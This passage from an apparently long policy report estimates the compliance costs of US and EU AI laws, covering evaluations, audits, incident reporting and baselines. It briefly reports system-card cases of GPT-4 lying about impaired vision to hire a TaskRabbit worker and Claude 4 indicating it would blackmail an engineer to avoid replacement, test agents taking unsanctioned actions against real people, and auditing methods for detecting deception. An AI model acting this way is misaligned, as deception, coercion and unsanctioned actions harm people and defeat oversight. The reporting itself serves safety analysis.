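The calculation leaves out how much AI saves, so it in effect assumes that, without a delay, AI would save a firm its entire operating budget. ACT's own survey put the median saving at 8.9 percent. Multiplying by that figure reduces the loss from a year's delay to about $28,000, and the loss from a three-month delay from $78,000 to $7,000. This correction alone lowers the total per firm from between $109,000 and $375,000 to between $38,000 and $90,000.

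The American answers provide a rough baseline. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet 44 percent of developers there said that regulation had delayed their launches, compared with 58 percent in Europe. Differences between the two groups of firms could account for some of that gap, and most of the American respondents with delays called them moderate. Even so, ACT's formula attributes all of the European delays to European rules, although many firms under much lighter rules also report delays.

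### The official American estimates

California's privacy agency proposed rules in 2024 for businesses that handle personal data in risky ways or use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Economists working for the agency estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, after talking to people in the industry. They priced the time at $56.40 an hour, the simple average of the wages of an office assistant, a compliance officer and a lawyer:

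120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

For automated decisions, they estimated 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. They based these hours on their own understanding of what the rule added to existing duties, so the baseline is implicit. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

The total cost depended heavily on how many businesses would have to comply. The economists didn't know that number, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, and averaged the three results. The average first-year cost was $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions.

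Rinehart reasonably criticises the averaging, since an average of three guesses about coverage hides the uncertainty that a reader most needs to see. He also notes that a small firm without its own experts might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760.

His own long-run totals, however, appear to be about ten times too high. Using the official numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But a first year at $207 million and nine more at $31 million to $62 million each add up to between $486 million and $765 million, even before discounting. For automated decisions, the same calculation gives $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, while he reports $18 billion to $28 billion.

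The original $835 million estimate applies to a draft that the agency narrowed before adopting the rules. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California's government, reported in May 2025 that the changes had reduced the estimated first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million. The agency's staff expected that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The final rules took effect in January 2026, with the requirements for automated decisions following a year later.

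The Commerce Department's estimate concerned companies much more like those covered by the Illinois Act. In 2024 it proposed that developers of the most advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters report to the government every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies". Each company would spend about 333 hours a year if there were 15, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, and 1,000 hours a year if there were five.

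Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100 an hour, the lower figure would be 5,700 hours, more than the department expected from all the companies together. Wan's business wouldn't have had to file, so this is an outsider's guess. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so there are no filings to check either number against.

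### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart suspected that the official numbers were too low, so he prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each rule.

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
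| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce reports, first year | 333 | 280 | Grok 380, Claude 1,140 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", and took this as a sign that officials systematically underestimate them. But the models' first-year estimates were not consistently much higher than the official ones. For the Commerce reports, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was only 14 percent above it. ChatGPT's estimate for automated decisions was also mostly below the official figure. Only Claude's estimates were well above the official figures for all three rules. In June, Rinehart described the same results more cautiously, saying that the models' figures were often similar to the official ones but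 higher for later years.

His case is strongest for the later years. All three models gave higher estimates of continuing work than the California economists, who had little basis for their estimate of 15 to 30 percent. A business has to keep its assessments current and send the state a certification every year, so a low figure for later years is somewhat suspect.

But agreement between language models is weak evidence even when it occurs. The models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes trade groups' complaints about compliance costs, so they could all make the same error. They also had no timesheets from companies that had done the work, because the rules were new. Rinehart was inspired by Park and colleagues (2024), who had models imitate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with each person, then compared the models' answers with the person's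 own. Rinehart's models had no interviews with compliance officers, and there were no real hours to compare with their answers.

Researchers could test the method on older rules by asking models to estimate, from the text of each rule alone, how many hours its required reports take. They could then compare the estimates with the records of companies that have filed those reports for years. If the models came closer than the official forecasts had, their estimates for new AI laws would deserve more weight. Models more capable than those of early 2025 might do better, but only this comparison would show it.

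For the RAISE Act, the models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart called the first-year figure the equivalent of a full-time employee, which is about right for the middle of the range. He argued that the spread showed how unpredictable the law could be, but it might instead show that the models are unreliable, since their estimates also differed for the Commerce rule, a much narrower reporting duty.

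The text he tested differs from the law that takes effect in January 2027. It banned the release of models with unreasonable risks, applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and required regular third-party audits, which the final Act does not. The hours also exclude computing and auditors' fees, which could cost far more than staff time.

Even if the estimate is right, the cost is small for the firms concerned. The highest hourly rate in Rinehart's work is $395, for a contract software engineer. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold.

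### Which way forecasts usually err

Older regulations offer little evidence that officials usually underestimate costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace-safety rules, with later assessments of their actual costs. The forecast total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

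For rules from the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as they were too low. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules led to less change than the agencies expected, since some firms already met the standard and others never complied. A rule that leads to less change also tends to prevent less harm, so the lower cost isn't entirely good news.

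A 2005 review of 47 federal rules by the White House's Office of Management and Budget also found that agencies tended to overestimate costs, though they overestimated benefits more. Neither set of rules was a random sample, because researchers can only study rules whose costs somebody later measured, and those may differ from the rest.

The totals in the AI estimates have a similar weakness. The €31 billion estimate was wrong mainly because it covered ten times too much AI, rather than because €29,277 was an unreasonable figure for one system. California's estimate fell by more than 80 percent when the agency reduced the number of businesses covered. Rinehart's preferred calculation raises the total by assuming that every business under California's privacy law complies, although Harrington and colleagues found that overestimates were already more common than underestimates.

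Their findings are less useful for judging how many hours a report takes. Many of the older rules required equipment, and engineers often found cheaper ways to meet them, whereas reporting duties consist mostly of staff time. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The office found that agencies often relied on the judgement of individual staff and seldom checked the results. Such estimates are unreliable, but they are not consistently too high or too low.

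Audits could cost more than forecast, at least in the first years. Certification bodies told Renda and colleagues that few of them had the expertise to examine AI, and that some avoided testing software because of the legal consequences of missing a defect. They and industry participants expected a shortage of assessors to raise prices at first, and experience to lower them later. If so, a forecast based mostly on long-run costs, like the EU study's, would be too low when the rules begin, even if it proved accurate ten years later.

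## What evaluations, audits and incident reports cost a developer

Forecasts for whole laws disagree partly because they start from averages, such as 17 percent of development cost. Analysts can also estimate a developer's costs by pricing each part of the work separately, including the computing for a test, the months it takes to build one, the auditor's fee and the hours of work after an accident. Recent prices exist for some items, but analysts have to guess at others, especially legal review and delayed launches.

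### Running the tests

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a model attempts while testers score the results. Many older evaluations were lists of questions. Newer ones often treat the model as an agent that works through each task in many steps, reading files and running commands, and the tester pays for every step. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the platform for sharing AI models, collected prices for putting one model or agent through a whole test:

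| Test | Tasks | Price of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Evaluation costs vary widely depending on the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and how long the tester lets it work. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent right.

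*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses cost records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Running one agent through the paper's selected tests cost a median of about $800. The most expensive runs on each test add up to about $7,600. The leaderboard's own figure for its total costs was $40,000. Ndzomga added up the leaderboard's costs after it had grown and got $46,000 for 242 runs. Because both totals come from the same leaderboard, the second doesn't independently confirm the first, though Hugging Face describes it as an independent reproduction.

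A single run is also weak evidence, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Hugging Face cites a case in which performance fell from 60 percent on one run to 25 percent when testers required consistent results over eight. Running Ndzomga's tests eight times would cost $6,400 at the median and about $61,000 at the top prices. Developers also test a model repeatedly while building it. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes development cycles with dozens of runs, and reports that one pass over a software test cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Running Ndzomga's tests eight times on each of ten versions of a model would cost about $610,000 at the top prices.

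Those prices are what outside customers pay, so they are probably higher than what a developer spends to test its own model. The developer pays only to run its chips, although it could have used them to serve customers instead. Prices also go out of date quickly. The $1,600 run in the table used Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $75 per million written. *TraceBench* (2026) lists the later Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, so the same number of tokens would cost about $530.

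Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen between nine-fold and 900-fold a year. Cottier still expects thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Reasoning models do better with more computing, so testers have to pay for long runs to find the most a model can do. The cost of adequately testing each new model may therefore not fall, even though repeating an old test gets cheaper.

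Developers can save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and left the ranking of agents nearly unchanged. This helps less with a safety framework, which has to define the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous. For that, the developer needs the score itself, not just the ranking. Predictions of full scores from reduced sets of tasks became much less accurate for agents that ran on unfamiliar software.

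Most of these tests measure coding, research and office work, so they are a better guide to computing prices than to the tests a developer would run for catastrophic risk. Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into, are closer to those tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The fastest run cost about $50 in computing, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

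On an easier range, the AI Security Institute averaged ten runs per model, each using up to 100 million tokens, for a total of up to a billion. At the GPT-5.5 prices listed in *TraceBench*, a billion tokens would cost $500 if the model only reread stored text and $30,000 if it wrote every token new. The bill would probably be nearer the lower figure because agents spend most of their tokens rereading their own history.

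### Building the tests

Building a test can cost far more than running it. Faisal reports that experts took five months to build Zero Energy. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000 a year, one engineer would cost $125,000 over that time, or 2,500 times the computing cost of the fastest run, and the institute presumably needed several people. Once every new model passes a test, as both OpenAI models did here, the test no longer shows which model is more capable, so the testers have to build a harder one. A developer should therefore budget for building tests every year.

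Some tests also need expensive material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said his company would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Each flaw also loses much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixes it.

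At the low end, developing *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in computing, not counting the researchers' time.

Testers also pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, includes 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours. At $395 an hour, the rate Rinehart used for a contract software engineer, 568 hours would cost about $224,000. This is a one-time expense for each test, while the developer pays for computing again with every model.

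### What an audit costs at each level of depth

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence, and judging it. In financial auditing, the methods already exist and thousands of clients share their cost. Few developers are large enough for Illinois to require an audit, so each may have to pay a substantial part of the cost of developing the methods.

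The most detailed price estimates come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions:

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Testing through the developer's interface; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
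| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some model internals; training and testing logs; safety records; staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Evasion methods unknown to experts | Several million dollars a year |

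Deeper audits cost more because auditors rely less on the developer's own claims. At AAL-1, a small team tests one system for a few weeks and mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, auditors watch training runs and releases as they happen, which takes permanent staff. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, so nobody has paid the prices in the last two rows.

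The paper offers all of these figures "with very high uncertainty" and doesn't break them down. A rough calculation for the lowest level, AAL-1, falls within the paper's range. Six auditors working 40 hours a week for ten weeks, at a hypothetical $200 an hour, would cost $480,000. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They are likely to know what such work costs, but their employers could gain from a law that requires more of it.

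The Illinois audit doesn't match any single level. The auditor has to report material departures from the developer's framework, which requires AAL-2's interviews and internal records because an AAL-1 audit can't reliably find gaps between documents and practice. But the Illinois Act doesn't require AAL-2's extensive attacks on the model, so the audit could cost less than a full AAL-2 audit. It probably can't reach AAL-3, because that level requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and in Illinois the developer hires its own. A price of around $1 million therefore seems plausible, though the first audits could easily cost more while few firms can do them.

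Independence rules could also favour large audit firms. Brundage and colleagues write that in other fields, an auditor's independence is usually considered threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. Under a 10 percent limit, only a firm with annual fees of at least $20 million could accept a $2 million audit. Small specialist evaluators would have to work as subcontractors to a larger firm, which would presumably add its own margin. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They also warn that auditors might refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits. Those that accept them may charge more to cover that risk.

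Actual fees are hard to find because developers and assessors negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential. Developers also have costs beyond the auditor's fee. If 30 employees each spent 20 hours on interviews and finding documents, at a hypothetical $150 an hour, their time would cost $90,000. Secure access could cost more than that. Brundage and colleagues describe monitored laptops, work at the developer's offices, and "clean rooms", which are isolated places for analysing confidential information. Researchers have also tested secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. None of these arrangements has a published price for a frontier model.

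Launch delay is potentially the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. The yearly Illinois audit need not delay a release, because it doesn't have to finish first. Outside testing before release could cause delay, but Axios reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. That suggests developers are shortening the tests to keep their launch dates.

### When data or computing can replace access

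A developer would spend less on secure rooms and expose fewer secrets if an auditor didn't need access to its model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when an auditor can do without that access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many questions and answers it received, and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's internal layers, beginning with the one closest to the output.

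Access made little difference in the fairness task, where the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers and gave the probe between four and 100 answers from each. With a reasonably large probe, more answers reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 and more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap between the groups runs from 0 to 1. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average answers, and anyone can measure averages from outside by asking enough questions.

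Access mattered far more when the developer might be cheating. In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. A probe with access only to the answers did no better than guessing, however much data or computing it had. It scored 0.50 on a standard measure, where 1.0 means it always rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Access to the numerical scores behind the answers raised this by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 questions per model, extra data hardly helped.

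The lie-detection task used four real language models, with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. More data could partly make up for less access. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the probe averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An auditor satisfied with 0.90 would therefore probably save money by collecting 2,900 more transcripts instead of using a secure room, but an auditor who needs 0.98 would still need the room.

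Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra data sometimes made them worse. The charts that compare resources also overstate the score an auditor would get with one attempt, because they show the best of 64 runs, picked using the test data.

The study doesn't estimate these costs in dollars. It measures computing by the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters and would cost very little to run. It also doesn't cover the document checks at the centre of the Illinois audit. But it suggests that a developer could most safely offer an auditor data instead of access when the audit measures something visible in the model's answers, and least safely when the audit checks whether the developer reported those answers honestly.

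### What an incident report involves

Filling in the form is a small part of the cost of an incident report, because the developer first has to notice the incident and find out what happened. The European Commission put the cost of reporting a cybersecurity incident at €440, which is 11 hours' work at the €40 hourly rate it used for AI Act registrations.

Investigating an incident can take a lot of staff time. During one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They then found that agents had misbehaved in 10 of the test's 122 runs, and catalogued 19 actions. The institute hasn't said how long this took, but if each run took three hours to check, checking all 122 would take one person about nine weeks. According to Goyal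 and colleagues, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 took three researchers six days and covered only seven agreed questions.

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so the laws don't strictly require a night shift, though a cautious developer might still want one. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If we assume each person costs $200,000 a year, five cost $1 million a year, even if the developer never files a report.

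The standard cost model can easily miss a fixed cost like this. For a developer that files two reports a year at €440 each, it would estimate a cost of €880, less than a thousandth of the cost of the night shift. The number of reports may also be very low, since even the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger California's reporting duty. Most of the work would go into monitoring systems and ruling out events that aren't reportable.

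Lawyers have to decide whether an event meets each state's definition of an incident, what the report may reveal, and whether the report could be used in a lawsuit. Legal review is probably the item with the least public evidence on price, which depends on privately negotiated hourly rates and on how unclear the event is.

Having three state laws adds to the legal work. All three cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a single accident can require three filings with two deadlines. The quarterly risk summaries for New York and Illinois normally add another eight filings a year. A working group that advised Governor Newsom had warned about this kind of duplication in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calling harmonising state rules "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

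### Automated compliance

Software could take over some of the repetitive work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes two programs, called the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector compares an AI system with the law and identifies any breach. The Mechanic then changes the system's data, code, model or documents to fix the breach, and the Inspector checks again. Marino and Lane argue that checking by hand is too slow, because the system may have changed by the time the check is finished.

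A frontier developer could save most easily on paperwork. Software could compare one framework with three states' requirements, fill in the same company details on each disclosure statement, or remind staff that a quarterly summary is due. It could also search logs for possible incidents, which would shorten the monitoring shifts if it didn't raise too many false alarms.

Marino and Lane offer a blueprint for such programs and a way to test them, but don't claim to have a finished one. Their Inspector would need complete and current information about the whole system and a way to verify data from outside suppliers, which they describe as an open problem. They consider its most dangerous mistake to be approving a system that breaks the law, because nobody would then fix it. A developer worried about fines would probably keep people to check the program's conclusions, at least at first, and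 so would save less.

Automation can't replace the Illinois auditor, who must be independent of the developer, but well-organised records would shorten the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower audit fees over time, as auditors spread their initial investment over more work. They also say that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving.

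Sharing results is a simpler way to save money. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests, because earlier testers published only a final score. If they published the full records, later testers could spend their budgets on something new. This works for public tests, but an auditor's private tests have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them.

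### Developer A's yearly bill

Developer A is an invented company with revenue of $1 billion a year. It has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, so in 2028 all three state laws will apply to it in full, including the Illinois audit. Every figure in its ledger is invented too:

| Item | Invented yearly cost | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation computing and contractors | $5.0 million | Substantive |
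| External audit | $2.0 million | Administrative |
| Staff for frameworks and transparency reports | $1.5 million | Mostly administrative |
| Staff for incident monitoring and reports | $1.0 million | Both |
| Outside counsel for duplicate state filings | $0.5 million | Administrative |
| **Total** | **$10.0 million** | |

The total is 1 percent of revenue, before subtracting anything Developer A would have spent without the laws. Half of it, $5.0 million, goes on evaluations. Public tests with eight repeats on ten versions of a model would cost only about $0.6 million, even at the highest prices Ndzomga recorded. The rest would have to pay for longer runs, specialist tests and the people who build them.

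The $2.0 million for the audit is twice the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-2, to allow for a shortage of auditors in the first year. At an invented rate of $1,000 an hour, the $0.5 million for outside counsel would buy 500 hours, or about ten a week. If software halved the cost of outside counsel and the framework staff, Developer A would save $1.0 million a year before paying for the software.

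A survey that counted only compliance staff, as the European Investment Bank's does, would capture $2.5 million of this cost, or 0.25 percent of revenue. It would leave out spending on the auditor, lawyers, contractors and computing.

The ledger omits launch delay, which could change the total more than any of the assumptions about fees. Suppose Developer A expects a new model to bring in an extra $100 million a year. If the laws delayed its release by two weeks and the company never made up the lost sales, it would lose $3.8 million in revenue, almost twice the cost of the audit. It would lose less in profit, because it would also avoid the cost of serving those customers.

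## Separating the cost of the law from work developers would do anyway

Developer A's bill of $10.0 million includes work that the company would do even if none of the three state laws existed. A company that sells an AI model has its own reasons to find out what the model can do, how customers might misuse it and whether anyone could steal it. Counting all of that work as a compliance cost overstates what the laws cost. The error can be very large for frontier developers, because the leading companies were already doing much of what the laws require.

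### What developers did before the laws

California's legislators, like New York's, acknowledged this in the law itself. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Anthropic supported the bill and said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models become more capable, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

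Published system cards are better evidence than either statement, because anyone can check them. The committee's analysis took two of its examples of worrying behaviour from cards by OpenAI and Anthropic, though no American law required either company to publish these results. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described an experiment in which the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and then indicated that it would blackmail him.

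SB 53 accepts system cards as transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* points out that a developer whose voluntary card already contains the required facts and risk summaries complies without writing a second document.

Illinois is slightly stricter. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a system card can satisfy the content requirements, but the clause allowing this does not cover the requirement for a machine-readable format. A developer that publishes its card as an ordinary PDF may therefore have a little extra work.

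The baseline varies between developers. According to the committee's analysis, model cards differ widely in detail and depth. A company that used to publish a short card with no risk assessment will have to add much more under the law than Anthropic will, so applying Anthropic's baseline to every developer would underestimate the total cost. The law is also most likely to change the behaviour of the companies that have the most to add.

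### Why the baseline is uncertain

No one can observe what Developer A would have spent in 2028 without the laws. The company's spending before the laws took effect can serve as an estimate, but it could be too high or too low.

The estimate of what a company would do without the law would be too high if the company did some of its voluntary work because it expected regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and outside auditors, in 2024, and the industry couldn't be sure that Governor Newsom would veto it. A developer that wrote a framework that year to prepare for a law, or to persuade legislators that they didn't need one, was already responding to regulation, so that spending is a cost of regulation even though it came before the law. The members of the EU's AI Pact are a clear case,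 since they pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. The motives behind the American frameworks are much harder to establish.

Past spending would also overstate what developers would spend without the law if their voluntary work would have declined. Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that tests thoroughly pays for the tests and may launch later than a rival that doesn't, and the pressure to cut back on safety work grows with competition. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction from a company that wanted the bill to pass, and the letter gives no example of a lab that had already cut back.

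On the other hand, spending might have risen without any law. More capable models need harder and longer tests, and a developer with more customers has more to lose from an accident. In that case, a 2025 baseline would be too low for 2028, and the analyst would count growth that the law didn't cause as part of its cost.

An analyst has to measure the law's costs and benefits against the same baseline. If Developer A would have stopped half of its testing without the law, the law costs more, but its benefits include the tests it preserved. If Developer A would have kept testing as before, the law costs less and achieves less. A critic therefore can't count all the tests as a cost of the law and then argue that the law is pointless because developers would have run them anyway. A supporter likewise can't call the law cheap because developers already comply and then credit it with everything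 they do.

The laws also make voluntary work binding. Before SB 53, Developer A could have quietly dropped a planned test in a bad quarter. Now it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, unless it amends the framework and publishes the change with a justification. The lost flexibility has some value to the company but doesn't appear on any invoice. A cautious company might also delete its more ambitious promises and do less testing than before. The testing cost attributable to the law would then be negative, but only because the law had led the company to test less.

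### Developer A's attributable cost

Suppose that Developer A would spend $5.6 million a year on the same work without the laws. Like the rest of its ledger, these figures are invented:

| Item | Compliance cost | Baseline | Attributable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation computing and contractors | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| External audit | $2.0 million | $0 | $2.0 million |
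| Staff for frameworks and transparency reports | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Staff for incident monitoring and reports | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Outside counsel for duplicate state filings | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$10.0 million** | **$5.6 million** | **$4.4 million** |

The attributable cost is 0.44 percent of the company's $1 billion in revenue, compared with 1 percent before subtracting the work it would do anyway. Evaluations make up half of the full cost but less than a quarter of the attributable cost. The audit's share rises from a fifth to 45 percent, so the dispute over Illinois's audit clause concerns the largest cost the laws add.

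The audit's baseline is zero because Developer A would not have bought an audit without the law. A real company's baseline might be higher, since some developers already pay for outside testing. All three laws require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats this requirement as a policy that the developer describes for itself, which is much less than an audit. But if Developer A already spent $0.4 million on outside checks that the Illinois auditor could use instead of repeating, the audit's attributable cost would be $1.6 million.

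The result depends heavily on whether the voluntary work would have continued. If competition would have led Developer A to cut it by half, the baseline is $2.8 million and the attributable cost is:

$10.0 million − $2.8 million = $7.2 million

If Developer A would have stopped this work altogether without the laws, the whole $10.0 million is a cost of the laws. The $4.4 million figure therefore assumes that the company would have continued as before.

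### One framework, three laws

The cost of framework staff is hard to separate for a different reason, which is that one document serves three laws. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* goes through the two laws clause by clause and finds the same ten topics in both. The California text uses "approaches" for what a developer does about each topic and the New York text uses "handles", but Gluck thinks this difference may have no practical effect.

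If officials in each of the three states asked Developer A what its framework and transparency reports cost, the company could truthfully answer $1.5 million each time. A researcher who added up the answers would get $4.5 million for $1.5 million of work. Accountants call the shared $1.5 million a joint cost, and there are several ways to divide it.

Suppose that $1.2 million of the work is a common core that any one of the laws would require, and that each state's own details add $0.1 million. (This split is invented as well.) A single state's law would then cost $1.3 million if the other two didn't exist. The methods give these results, in millions of dollars:

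| Method | California | New York | Illinois | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the full cost to each state | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average: divide the total by three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Incremental, in the order of the start dates | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Incremental, treating each law as the last | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The incremental method measures the cost a law adds to that of the laws already in place. It suits a legislator deciding whether to pass or repeal one law. If Illinois repealed its framework duty and the other states kept theirs, Developer A would save $0.1 million, although the average method assigns Illinois a share of $0.5 million. Latham & Watkins expects the real increment to be small, advising clients that existing compliance programs should fit the Illinois rules "with only modest adjustments", apart from the audit. This is fairly good evidence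 because a law firm has little to gain from telling clients that they need less help, though the firm does not quantify the adjustments.

The incremental method is weak because it attributes nearly all of the cost to California simply for having gone first. If each state instead treats its own law as the last, the three estimates add up to $0.3 million and leave out the $1.2 million core. Small increments can also accumulate. If ten more states each added $0.1 million of their own details, each could accurately describe its law as cheap, but together they would cost Developer A another $1.0 million a year.

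The average method avoids both problems but doesn't predict what anyone would save. Game theory offers a version with a better justification, called the Shapley value. It considers every order in which the states could have acted, works out what each law adds in each order, and takes the average. Three states can act in six orders. Each state goes first in two of them, adding $1.3 million, and later in the other four, adding $0.1 million:

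(2 × $1.3 million + 4 × $0.1 million) ÷ 6 = $0.5 million

This matches the simple average only because the three laws in the example are equally demanding. If Illinois's details cost $0.4 million instead of $0.1 million, its share would rise to $0.8 million and the others would stay at $0.5 million. The simple average would spread Illinois's extra $0.3 million over all three states.

To find the combined cost of the three laws' framework duties, an analyst should count the $1.5 million once and subtract the $1.0 million baseline. Repealing all three duties would save Developer A the remaining $0.5 million, because it would still write a framework of its own. Only Illinois requires the audit, so the full $2.0 million audit cost is attributed to Illinois under every method.

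### Waste that anyone can identify

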